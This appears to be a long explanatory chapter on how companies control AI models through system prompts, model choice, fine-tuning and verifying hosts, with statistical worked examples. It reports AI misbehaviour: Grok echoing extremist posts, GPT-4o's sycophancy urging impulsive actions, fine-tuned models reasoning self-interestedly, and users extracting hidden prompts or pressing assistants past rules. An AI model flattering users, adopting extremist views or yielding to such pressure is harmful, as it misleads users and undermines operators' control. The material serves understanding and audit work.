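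- **15 July:** It deleted a line that allowed vulgarity. It also told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

xAI explained that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, had been searching for what Musk or the company thought.

xAI's account is plausible, but the prompt can't be the whole cause. Many companies tell their assistants to sound human and match a customer's tone, and those assistants don't praise Hitler. The lines had this effect in combination with the extremist posts that Grok was reading and with a model whose training didn't prevent it. In the earlier notation, the failure depended on s, x and θ together, though xAI could change s fastest.

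Other developers use that speed to fix problems. After an April 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter its users, OpenAI first edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly, then restored the earlier version of the model.

### What users know and what outsiders can check

Most users of AI products have some idea that hidden instructions exist. In the survey of 109 people for *Who Controls the Conversation?*, 43.1% knew about system prompts, 45% suspected that something like them existed and 11.9% had no idea. More than 90% of participants used AI at least weekly, so the general public probably knows less.

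About 89% of respondents wanted to be able to find out about system prompts, including 21% who wanted this only in certain situations, such as when a model gives legal or medical advice, although 72.5% accepted that publishing the prompts could create security risks. When asked what form the information should take, respondents gave 27% of their choices to the full prompt and 23% to a summary.

Participants were more cautious about editing the prompt. About 79% wanted some influence over it, but only 8% wanted unrestricted editing. Many preferred to choose from ready-made options or set a few preferences. One worried about unknowingly making the answers worse.

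Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude apps, and xAI publishes Grok's. The nine Anthropic prompts collected for the study in July 2025 averaged 11,714 characters, or roughly 2,000 words, and the four from xAI averaged 3,212. Microsoft publishes templates for its customers to adapt. One template instructs the model to decline to reveal its rules because they are "confidential and permanent".

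Most developers keep their prompts secret, perhaps to protect their methods or to make safeguards harder to get round. Some governments now require vendors to disclose prompts for compliance. Enthusiasts try to extract hidden prompts by persuading models to repeat them. The most popular collection of these prompts on GitHub had about 65,900 stars, the site's equivalent of likes, by July 2025. But a model can refuse, leave things out or invent a convincing prompt, so an extracted text doesn't prove what a company uses.

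Publishing system prompts at least lets outsiders see how a company changes them. Anthropic's published prompts at one point allowed Claude to write some sexual or violent fiction, but within months they prohibited graphic sexual or violent content. Without the earlier version to compare, a novelist whose requests suddenly failed could easily have blamed the model rather than the prompt.

Researchers can also test a published prompt by adding it to their own requests. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) did this while searching Claude models for unwanted behaviours learned from training data. Adding Anthropic's prompts greatly reduced these behaviours but didn't remove them. An auditor who tests a model without its system prompt may therefore find faults that users of the app rarely meet.

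If a model behaves the same way with the published prompt as it does in the company's app, that supports the company's claim to be using that prompt but doesn't prove it. The app may also add descriptions of tools, memories of earlier conversations or the user's location. Anthropic's published prompts cover only its own apps, so a customer of the furniture shop can't read the shop's prompt unless the shop publishes it.

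Even a company's own prompt file may not match what its software sends to the model. Nearly two months after xAI began publishing Grok's prompts, an update brought old instructions back into use, according to the company. To check a prompt properly, an auditor needs a record of the complete text the model received with each request, which normally only the company running the product can supply.

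## Choosing and replacing the model

Some models follow system prompts much more reliably than others, so the furniture shop might improve compliance with its refund rule more by switching models than by rewording the rule.

An organisation can change how its system behaves by choosing a different model. In the earlier notation, the shop replaces one θ with another and gets everything the new developer's training put there, including knowledge, tone, refusals and mistakes. It can only accept or reject these together. If model A writes kinder replies and model B reads photographs of receipts more accurately, the shop can't get both strengths in one model by selection alone. It can settle for one model, use each for a different job, or try to correct the one it picks with a prompt or fine-tuning.

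### What a company can choose between

A company chooses a provider and then one of that provider's models. Providers usually offer large and small models and a few older versions. Upgrading to a newer model from the same provider also replaces the model, because the parameters change even though the name may barely change.

The company also chooses between a hosted service and open weights that it runs itself. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that cost and the freedom to customise are drawing American companies to Chinese open-weight models, and that much of this use is hard to track. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* gives the example of Cursor, which built its own coding model by fine-tuning a Chinese one. A firm that picks Cursor's model therefore also gets much of what the Chinese developer put into the original.

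The developer of a hosted model can add filters and update them. A company that runs open weights has to supply its own filters, but its copy of the model stays the same. It can also pay another company to host the weights, and then it depends on that company to run the right file.

### From task to test

Suppose the shop wants a model to read each complaint and decide whether to offer a repair, offer a replacement or pass it to staff. The shop should first write down its criteria for success: the model's decision matches an experienced employee's, the reply never promises a refund, and each complaint costs less than two pence to handle.

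The shop then collects 100 old complaints and records the right decision for each. The set should include difficult cases, such as blurred photographs and letters about two faults. It should also stay private, because a developer may train a model on public questions, and the model can then score well on them without being good at the task.

Every candidate model should get the same complaints in the same software, but not necessarily the same prompt wording. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests models, found that a Chinese model scored 5–10% lower on mathematics without a prompt from its developer. Lambert and Brand (2025), in *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, argue that when models are tested on working with tools, the surrounding software affects the score as much as the model does.

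Once the shop has chosen a model, it should keep the version fixed by requesting the model under a dated name, if the provider offers one. It should also record the prompt and settings it tested. When a new version comes out, the shop should test it on the same 100 complaints before switching.

A company can do this only if it knows where it uses each model. *Your Model Is a Dependency* (Soto Valero, 2026) cites a survey of 26 systemically important banks in which fewer than half had a central, tool-based inventory of their AI.

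### Why 92 may not beat 88

Suppose model A decides 92 of the 100 complaints correctly and model B decides 88. The complaints are only a sample of those the shop will receive, so each score has a margin of error. For a proportion p measured on n cases, the usual 95% margin is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The margin for model A is 1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 100), or 5.3 percentage points, and for model B it is 6.4 points. If the two scores are independent, the 4-point gap between them has a margin of √(5.3² + 6.4²), or 8.3 points. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 12 points in A's favour to 4 in B's.

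Since both models handled the same complaints, the shop can compare them better by looking only at the complaints that one model got right and the other got wrong. Soto Valero recommends paired tests of this kind before every upgrade. Suppose A alone was right on nine complaints and B alone on five. If the models were equally good, each of these 14 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as nine to five would happen 42% of the time.

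Even the most favourable case for A is inconclusive. In that case, A was right on every complaint B got right and on four more, so all four disagreements favour A. If the models were equally good, all four would favour the same model one time in eight. If the shop treats the two scores as independent, it would need to test about 430 complaints to reduce the margin of error on their difference to 4 points. Without a test that large, it can reasonably pick the cheaper model.

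Rare, serious mistakes need separate attention because a small test can miss them. If neither model promised a refund in 100 tests, either could still promise one in about 3% of complaints.

### What official comparisons add

Most companies can't test every model, so they start from published comparisons. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, on nine sets of tasks and concluded that it was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own results had put it about two months behind. The table shows some of CAISI's results.

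| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, private) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated) |
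| Overall score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

CAISI calculates the overall score using item response theory, a method for marking exams. It gives each model an ability a and each task a difficulty d, and assumes that the chance of success is σ(a − d), where σ is the same function as in preference tuning. It then fits the abilities and difficulties to all the results. Every 400 points on CAISI's scale multiplies the odds of success by about ten, so GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points gives it about 14 times DeepSeek's odds. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

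Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, object that the last three tests in the table account for the huge difference. CAISI ran only part of the hacking test on DeepSeek and estimated the rest, outsiders can't inspect PortBench, and CAISI scored the puzzles differently from the public ranking. Brand and Lambert also think simple test software hides what both open and closed models can do. Brand believes open models are closer to the leaders than Lambert does.

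Other measures give a smaller gap. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The Decoder points to another independent index in which the gap between American and Chinese models has stayed fairly constant, whereas CAISI's chart shows it widening.

The Decoder also suspects a political agenda, and there is reason for caution. When NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, announced an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates". The centre has since been renamed, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists helping to ensure American dominance of international standards among the centre's duties.

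But CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and private tasks are harder to train for. It also published findings that favour the Chinese models. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. DeepSeek charged more than twice as much per token of uncached input, so a buyer comparing only that price would have wrongly expected it to cost more on most of the tests. The shop should therefore compare what each model costs to handle a complaint from start to finish.

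CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had mixed findings. None of 31 publicly known attacks, hidden in material such as emails and documents, made the model carry out an attacker's task. However, it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and it never refused in ten tasks that involved building a working cyberattack. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 43.8%, with standard errors of about 5 points each, so the gap is too small to be a reason to prefer either model.

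The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found GLM-5.2 about level with Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks, as CAISI had. The two institutes then tested a newer Chinese model together in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, which the institutes did not name.

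A furniture shop has little use for a model's hacking score. It would mainly use these reports to draw up a shortlist, and they go out of date quickly. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, five weeks after CAISI's report on GLM-5.2.

### When software picks the model

A router is software that chooses a model for each request. It can save money by sending easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large model. If q₁(x) is the probability that it sends message x to the first of two models, and q₂(x) the probability for the second, the product's behaviour is a mixture:

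p(y | s, x) = q₁(x) × p_θ₁(y | s, x) + q₂(x) × p_θ₂(y | s, x)

Suppose the large model breaks the shop's refund rule in 2% of difficult conversations and the small one in 15%. If the router sends a tenth of these conversations to the small model, the system breaks the rule in 3.3% of them. If it sends half of them there during a busy week, the figure rises to 8.5%, although nobody has changed either model or the prompt.

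OpenAI made routing familiar to the public in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, the router chose a model based on the type and complexity of a request, whether it needed tools, and explicit instructions such as "think hard". It also learned from users' behaviour. Users who reached their usage limits got smaller versions. Fortune (2025) reported that many people thought GPT-5 was a single model, and that many critics blamed the router for the disappointing launch.

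Within about a week OpenAI let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. In December 2025 it removed the router for free users and those on its $5 plan. They got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series, by default, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. A default is a simpler form of selection than a router, but OpenAI still chooses the model for users who don't change it.

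OpenAI also makes the choice of model for large customers. Its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* says that all Enterprise and Edu workspaces moved to the newest models automatically with GPT-5.5, and that they can turn older models back on only for a limited period.

Companies whose software sends requests through an API normally name the model they want. Some instead use a routing service such as OpenRouter, or write their own rules for when to switch models.

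In all these cases, the organisation that sets the list of candidate models and the rule for choosing among them is selecting the model, even though software makes each choice. A user who writes "think hard" can influence the result but can't add a model to the list. A deployer that accepts its provider's router lets the provider select the model, and should at least record which model answered each request. Without that record, it can't tell whether a bad answer came from a faulty model or from a router that sent the question to the wrong one.

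### Updates and retirements

A provider can change the model behind a name. Many providers offer both a dated name, which refers to one version, and an undated name, which the provider can switch to a newer version when it chooses. OpenAI released versions of GPT-4 in March and June 2023, which score 126.0 and 121.8 respectively on Epoch AI's index of ability. The margins of error overlap, so the drop may be due to chance, but an update doesn't guarantee an improvement. A company whose software requested "GPT-4" without a date would have moved from the March version to the June one without changing its software.

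A dated model name prevents that kind of change only until the provider retires the version. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and removed it from ChatGPT about four months later, on 11 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's standard model in August 2025, people complained that they had lost something they used as a therapist, friend or romantic partner. heise online's *GPT-5 too unfriendly* reports that OpenAI gave paying users GPT-4o back after a week. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

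On 13 February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be hundreds of thousands of people. The figure may also understate demand, since OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying subscribers.

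The protests resumed, and one Reddit user quoted by TechRadar urged others to start petitions. Some people tried to build their own versions of GPT-4o, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Users can instruct another model to be warm and give it examples of old conversations, but they can't copy GPT-4o's parameters, which OpenAI never published. OpenAI said that newer models had addressed most of the complaints and that it wanted to focus on the models most people use. According to The Decoder, GPT-4o was known for a people-pleasing style, so some of what its users missed may have been a fault.

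Retirement dates also depend on the host. GPT-4o stayed in OpenAI's API after it left ChatGPT, and Microsoft sets its own dates for the OpenAI models on its cloud service. This confuses customers. In *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*, a post on Microsoft's forum, Patel (2026) asked which notice applied, so they could switch models before a live product stopped working. A deployer needs to know its own host's date and test a replacement before then. The deployer's contract may entitle it to notice of such changes.

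### Checking which model a host runs

Soto Valero warns that a company can fix a model's name but "cannot pin the computation behind it". A host may quantise the model, which means storing its parameters with fewer digits to save memory, or secretly run a cheaper one. Quantisation isn't necessarily dishonest. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in a compressed form because Z.ai itself seems to serve that form. CAISI checked that its copy worked properly by reproducing some of Z.ai's published scores, and a deployer can check a host in the same way.

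*Model Equality Testing* (2024) introduced a more general check. The tester sends the same prompts to the host and to a trusted copy of the model, collects many replies from each, and asks whether both sets could have come from the same probabilities. It measures the difference with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = similarity within the host's replies + similarity within the trusted replies − 2 × similarity between the two sets

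Each term is an average over pairs of replies. Suppose a prompt asks for a number, and the trusted copy replies "7" 60% of the time and "3" 40% of the time, while the host does the reverse. If replies count as similar only when they are identical, two replies from the same set match with probability 0.52 and two from different sets with probability 0.48, so MMD² is 0.52 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.48, or 0.08. If the two models were the same, it would be 0. Real samples vary by chance, so the tester shuffles the replies between the sets many times to see how large a difference chance alone produces.

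The study used a million replies from five models, including quantised copies and copies with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies generated text. With an average of ten replies per prompt, the test detected the typical alteration about 77% of the time. The team also checked 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 of them gave replies that didn't match those produced with Meta's published parameters. The test can't identify the cause of a mismatch, so this doesn't show that the 11 hosts were cheating.

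Newer checks use fewer resources or are harder to fool. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies a model from the spread of its one-token answers to an everyday question, as in the example with 7 and 3. A dishonest host would struggle to recognise such a question and treat it differently.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. One reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" gave answers to mathematics and science questions that differed statistically from those of the official models, and a separate identification method also pointed to a mismatch. Passing such a test doesn't prove that a service provides the official model, since the test covers only the questions asked.

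A host can also cheat on only some requests. If it sends a tenth of them to the substitute in the earlier example, its replies shift from 60% and 40% to 58% and 42%, and MMD² is 0.0008, a hundredth of the 0.08 it would be if every request went to the substitute. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore looks for individual replies that the claimed model would be very unlikely to give. An honest host's unusual temperature or hidden system prompt tends to shift all the replies, while partial substitution adds a few odd ones.

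Hidden system prompts can also cause text-based tests to flag honest hosts as dishonest. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead compares which tools a model calls. This method detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models tested, but it also wrongly flagged honest hosts in 7% of the tests where they had added a system prompt. That error rate is still too high to treat a flag as proof of dishonesty. If 100 hosts all added system prompts and five were dishonest, the test would flag those five and also six or seven honest ones.

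All these checks assume there is one correct model to compare with. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) objects that a provider's ordinary operations can change how a service behaves even though the provider considers the model unchanged. It also cites research in which software-only checks did not reliably detect subtle substitutions. Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model's parameters, so at best they can compare a reseller's replies with those from the developer's own service, or that service's current replies with its earlier ones. A company that runs open weights on its own computers can directly compare its file with the published one.

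## How the five activities compare in degree of control

Training can change almost anything about a model, but a developer can't easily undo a mistake made in training. A system prompt can change less, but a company can rewrite it in minutes. The table rates each of the five activities on the six measures of control.

| | Reach | Reliability | Persistence | Precision | Reversibility | Visibility |
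|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Widest | Good in familiar situations, uncertain elsewhere | High | Low | Poor | Low |
| Hyperparameters | None alone | Depends on the data and rewards | Same as the training they govern | Low | Poor, as it takes another run | Very low |
| Fine-tuning | Medium | Good on requests like the examples | Medium | Low to medium | Good if the company keeps the original | Low |
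| System prompt | Whatever the model can already do | Poor to very good, depending on the model | Low to medium | Medium | Very good | Low unless published |
| Model selection | Whatever is on offer, as a package | Testable in advance | Same as the chosen model's | Lowest | Good until the old model retires | Medium |

Hyperparameter tuning cannot give a model new behaviours by itself, because it only strengthens or weakens what the model learns from the data and rewards. It is also imprecise, because one setting affects everything the model learns.

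Training is hard to reverse because a developer can't edit the parameters to remove just one thing the model has learned. The developer can go back to an earlier saved version, but then loses everything else the model has learned since.

Even a one-line instruction in a system prompt can have wider effects than its author intended. xAI told Grok to match the tone of the posts it answered, and Grok copied the views of extremists.

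Model selection is the least precise activity because it changes everything at once. But a company can test a finished model before adopting it, whereas a developer finds out only after training what it has produced. A product's maker may also name the model it uses, although customers can't easily check that the name is right.

### Experiments that compare methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering on the same task, which was to make a model work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to ordinary instructions. The tests used 500 concepts and two small Google models, the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction to include the concept.

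A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points on each of three criteria, which were including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a 0 on any criterion makes the overall score 0.

| Method | 2-billion model | 9-billion model |
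|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| Training small changes to internal values (LoReFT) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | Not tested |
| Fine-tuning with an adapter (LoRA) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Steering in a direction learned from examples (ReFT-r1) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Steering with a sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting was clearly ahead only on the larger model. The fine-tuning methods also used only 72 examples per concept, fewer than the 100 that Google recommends as a minimum, and full fine-tuning covered only 20 concepts. The results therefore show that a good prompt can beat a small fine-tuning job. They don't measure persistence, because no user tried to talk the model out of mentioning the bridge.

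Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute the last row. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits a model's internal activity into many features, which researchers label and can then strengthen to steer the model. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that poor labels had weakened the result. They matched features to the tags people put on online forum posts, such as "baseball", and chose the strength separately for each feature. Steering then did nearly as well as the adapters, but still not as well as prompting. They add that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair because the model's developer had trained it to follow instructions. But a company choosing a method can benefit from that training without paying for it.

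Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, examined what happens when fine-tuning and a system prompt conflict. For each of three open models with 9 to 12 billion parameters, they fine-tuned one copy on everyday rules about fairness and another on reversed, self-interested versions of those rules. They then ran the original and both copies with no added system prompt, with one that called for honesty and fairness, and with one that called for the opposite.

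Each combination responded to 100 dilemmas. In one type, an assistant in a personnel department discovers that someone was appointed through favouritism, and must either process the decision silently or tell the rejected candidate. Two researchers classified the reasons given in 20 replies per combination, without knowing which combination had produced each reply.

With no added prompt, the Llama model fine-tuned on self-interested rules gave self-interested reasons 85% of the time. With the prompt for honesty and fairness, all 20 of its replies appealed to moral principles. With the opposite prompt, the original model, without the harmful fine-tuning, gave self-interested reasons 85% of the time. Fine-tuning had changed the model's default, but a prompt could override the default in either direction. This is why the table rates fine-tuning only "medium" for persistence.

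The adapters were small and the training short, so a prompt might not override heavier fine-tuning as easily. Even with 20 good replies out of 20, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14%. The effect also varied between models. After the same self-interested fine-tuning and with no added prompt, Qwen still gave moral reasons about 70% of the time. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice.

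Even the well-meant fine-tuning on the fair rules made the Llama model do worse on 1,819 other test cases, where the share of its answers that were both correct and consistent with its stated rule fell from 90.3% to 67.4%. The size of that fall is uncertain, because the two AI judges often disagreed about consistency.

### What a prompt can reach in principle

If the right prompt could produce any behaviour, a company would seldom need the other four activities. Theorists have studied the extent to which prompts can do this, and their answers depend heavily on their assumptions.

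Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, borrowed their approach from control engineering. They call an output y reachable from a text x if some prompt makes the model continue x with y. R_k(x) is the set of outputs that prompts of at most k tokens can reach. A model is k-ε controllable on a collection of pairs (x, y) if:

Pr[y is not in R_k(x)] ≤ ε

For example, with k = 10 and ε = 0.03, prompts of up to ten tokens can produce at least 97% of the wanted outputs.

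"What's the Magic Word? A Control Theory of LLM Prompting" used a computer search to find prompts that would make Falcon and Llama models continue short Wikipedia passages with a chosen token. Prompts of up to ten tokens could produce the passage's real next token over 97% of the time, and any of the model's 75 most probable tokens at least 85% of the time. When the targets were drawn evenly from the most to the least probable tokens, prompts for Falcon-7B succeeded only 46% of the time. Yet four or fewer prompt tokens could sometimes turn one of the least likely tokens into the most likely. The search can miss prompts that work, so these percentages are minimums.

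They also proved a limit for a single attention layer, the part of a model in which tokens exchange information. If the fixed text pushes the layer's output too far from the target, no prompt of k tokens can correct it. The largest deviation a prompt can correct grows at most in proportion to k. The theorem doesn't cover a whole model.

Reliable control requires much more than reachability:

- **Reachability:** for each x, some prompt s produces the wanted output.
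- **Control:** one prompt s produces an acceptable reply for nearly every x.

The search could pick a new prompt for every passage, but a bank has to write its system prompt before it knows what customers will ask. The experiments also covered only one token of output, and the model always output its most probable token. A wanted token with a probability of 0.4 counts as reached if every other token has less, but at a temperature of 1 the model would output something else 60% of the time. Reachability can also help an attacker. Other researchers had used the search method that the team used for longer prompts to find text that breaks models' safeguards.

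Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, compared prompting with fine-tuning. They studied prefixes, which are trained numbers inserted ahead of the text at every layer. Any text prompt has an equivalent prefix, but most prefixes have no equivalent in text, so a limit on prefixes also applies to prompts. When an attention layer processes a word, it gives each other word a share of its attention. A prefix changes these shares as follows:

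new share for a word = old share × (1 − share taken by the prefix)

Suppose "tomato" gives 0.6 of its attention to "salad" and 0.3 to "red". If a prefix takes half of the attention, the shares become 0.3 and 0.15, so "salad" still gets twice as much as "red". Fine-tuning can change which word gets more. In one experiment, a small model trained to sort numbers in ascending order learned to sort them in descending order through full fine-tuning but not through a prefix. Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts can bring out and combine a model's existing skills but may not teach it a task that needs new attention patterns.

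The formula holds only where the prefix leaves the layer's other inputs unchanged, as in the first layer. The prefix changes the first layer's output, so attention in later layers can shift. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports experiments showing that prefixes can change attention patterns significantly, but that prefix-tuning still performed badly. A workshop version of the 2023 paper describes prompts and prefixes as "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning, but the later version replaces "strictly" with "potentially".

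The number of possible system prompts also limits control. With a vocabulary of three words, there are 27 ways to assign a one-word reply to each one-word message, but there are only three one-word system prompts, so they can select at most three of the 27.

Other results seem to contradict this, but they prove only that some model can be prompted to compute a very wide range of functions, and don't show that a commercial chatbot can. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) proves that prefixing a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function, and gives bounds on how long a prefix must be to imitate a function to a desired precision. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that one fixed model exists that can compute anything a computer can, given the right prompt.

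*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) shows how little such universality means in practice. It proves that even a one-layer network with random, untrained parameters can approximate a broad class of functions if it is given a suitable soft prompt, which consists of freely chosen numbers instead of words. Such a network contains no knowledge of language, so the prompt has to supply everything specific to the task.

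Results about models with fixed training show tighter limits on prompting. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs small sets of examples that a fixed one-layer model can't learn through any soft prompt. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) gives the simple case of a model trained to predict tosses of coins with every possible bias. No prompt can adapt it perfectly to coins that always have one of two particular biases, because a long record of tosses can narrow the possibilities to one bias but can't leave exactly two. Changing the model's parameters allows more flexibility.

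In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) study prompts made of ordinary tokens, like those a company would write. They prove that finding the best prompt of reasonable length is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. They also prove that for some sets of questions, every model has at least one set of answers that no prompt can make it give.

A system prompt's length also affects how much control it gives. When the prompt is far longer than the question and answer, the model can end up giving the same answer to different questions. If the prompt is far shorter than the answer, its direct effect fades as the answer grows. An instruction to write in Welsh can still work in a long answer, because a reply that begins in Welsh tends to continue in Welsh. But with a ban on recommending investments, the first ten paragraphs may contain nothing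 that helps the model follow the ban in the eleventh.

Yu and colleagues also calculate how far a prompt's score on N tests can differ from its score on all future cases:

difference ≤ [√(8L × ln(T + 1)) + √(0.5 × ln(1/δ))] ÷ √N

L is the maximum length of the prompt in tokens, T is the size of the vocabulary, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For a 500-token prompt, a vocabulary of 100,000 and δ = 0.05, guaranteeing a difference of at most 10 percentage points takes about 4.7 million tests. It takes so many because the guarantee covers every possible prompt of that length, including one that happens to suit the tests. If a company finishes its prompt before testing it on fresh cases, about 100 tests give similar precision.

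### What each kind of access allows

An organisation's control also depends on what its supplier lets it touch.

| Access | Train from the start | Set hyperparameters | Fine-tune | Write the system prompt | Choose the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished application | No | No | No | No, but users can sometimes add instructions | Only from a menu, if there is one |
| Programming interface (API) | No | No, only decoding settings and effort | No | Yes, below the provider's own rules | Any that the provider offers |
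| Hosted fine-tuning | No | A few | Yes, if the provider accepts the data | Yes | Only those open to fine-tuning |
| Open weights | No | All those for fine-tuning | Yes | Yes, the whole text | Any open model |
| Own training | Yes | All | Yes | Yes | Any, including new ones |

A company that moves from an API to open weights can fine-tune freely but gives up the strongest closed models, so more access doesn't always mean a better result. Open weights also allow activation steering, which Wu and colleagues could test only because they had access to the models' internal values.

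Small fine-tuning jobs don't need much equipment. Nguyen and colleagues ran all of theirs on part of a single chip.

### A bank that must not recommend investments

Suppose a bank has API access and wants its assistant to explain investments but never recommend a particular one. The assistant may say what an index fund is, but it must not tell a customer to buy a named fund.

The bank would probably start with the system prompt: "Explain types of investment, but never advise a customer to buy, sell or hold a specific one. Offer an appointment with an adviser." This takes minutes to write and perhaps a few days to test. A good model will usually follow the rule, but a persistent customer may get round it, as users did in about 15% of attempts on the average model in the 2026 tests. The model can also give advice without breaking the rule's wording: "Fund A has the lowest fees and suits people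 your age."

The bank could next try other models by writing 300 conversations in which customers press for a tip and running them on each model with the same prompt. Its current model might break the rule in 12 conversations and another model in 3. Switching would take staff time and might raise the price per reply. The new model may also explain mortgages less clearly, and the bank will have to repeat the tests when the provider retires it.

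If that isn't enough, the bank could fine-tune a model on 500 example conversations, half showing the assistant declining to give a tip and half showing it fully answering ordinary investment questions. Without the second half, the model might learn to refuse to explain what a bond is. The computing may cost from a few dollars to several thousand, and expert staff to write the examples may cost more. Training can still fail on requests unlike the examples. It can also weaken other safeguards, and the bank may have to use an older model.

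Hyperparameters matter only when the bank fine-tunes a model. It could compare three learning rates, using about three times as much computation, and score each resulting model on both refusals and ordinary help. If none of the training examples involves a customer asking about cryptocurrency, changing the learning rate won't teach the model how to handle that question.

Training a model from scratch would let the bank leave investment advice out of the data. The model would then probably explain investments badly, and it could still recommend a fund that a customer described in the conversation. Even a small model would cost tens of thousands of dollars in computing, which makes little sense just to enforce one rule.

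None of these methods guarantees that the assistant will never recommend an investment. If customers press for a tip in 20,000 conversations a year and the best combination of methods fails in 1% of them, the assistant will make 200 recommendations a year. A filter that catches 95% of these leaves ten. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, the bank would need about 3,000 test conversations without a failure. It may be safer to have software send investment questions straight to an adviser, though the software will miss some of them.

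### ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025

OpenAI used training, a system prompt and model selection on the same product within a week in April 2025. It released an updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT over two days, 24 and 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

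OpenAI traced the problem to several changes in training that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited the flattery.

Suppose an honest reply to a bad business plan scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.9. If users' ratings count for 10% of the total, the honest reply has the higher total, 0.94 to 0.72. If they count for half, the flattering reply does, 0.80 to 0.70. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

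OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for flattery, and it released the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor safeguard because people who enjoy flattery will rate it highly.

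By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. But the model still had its learned tendency to flatter. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable.

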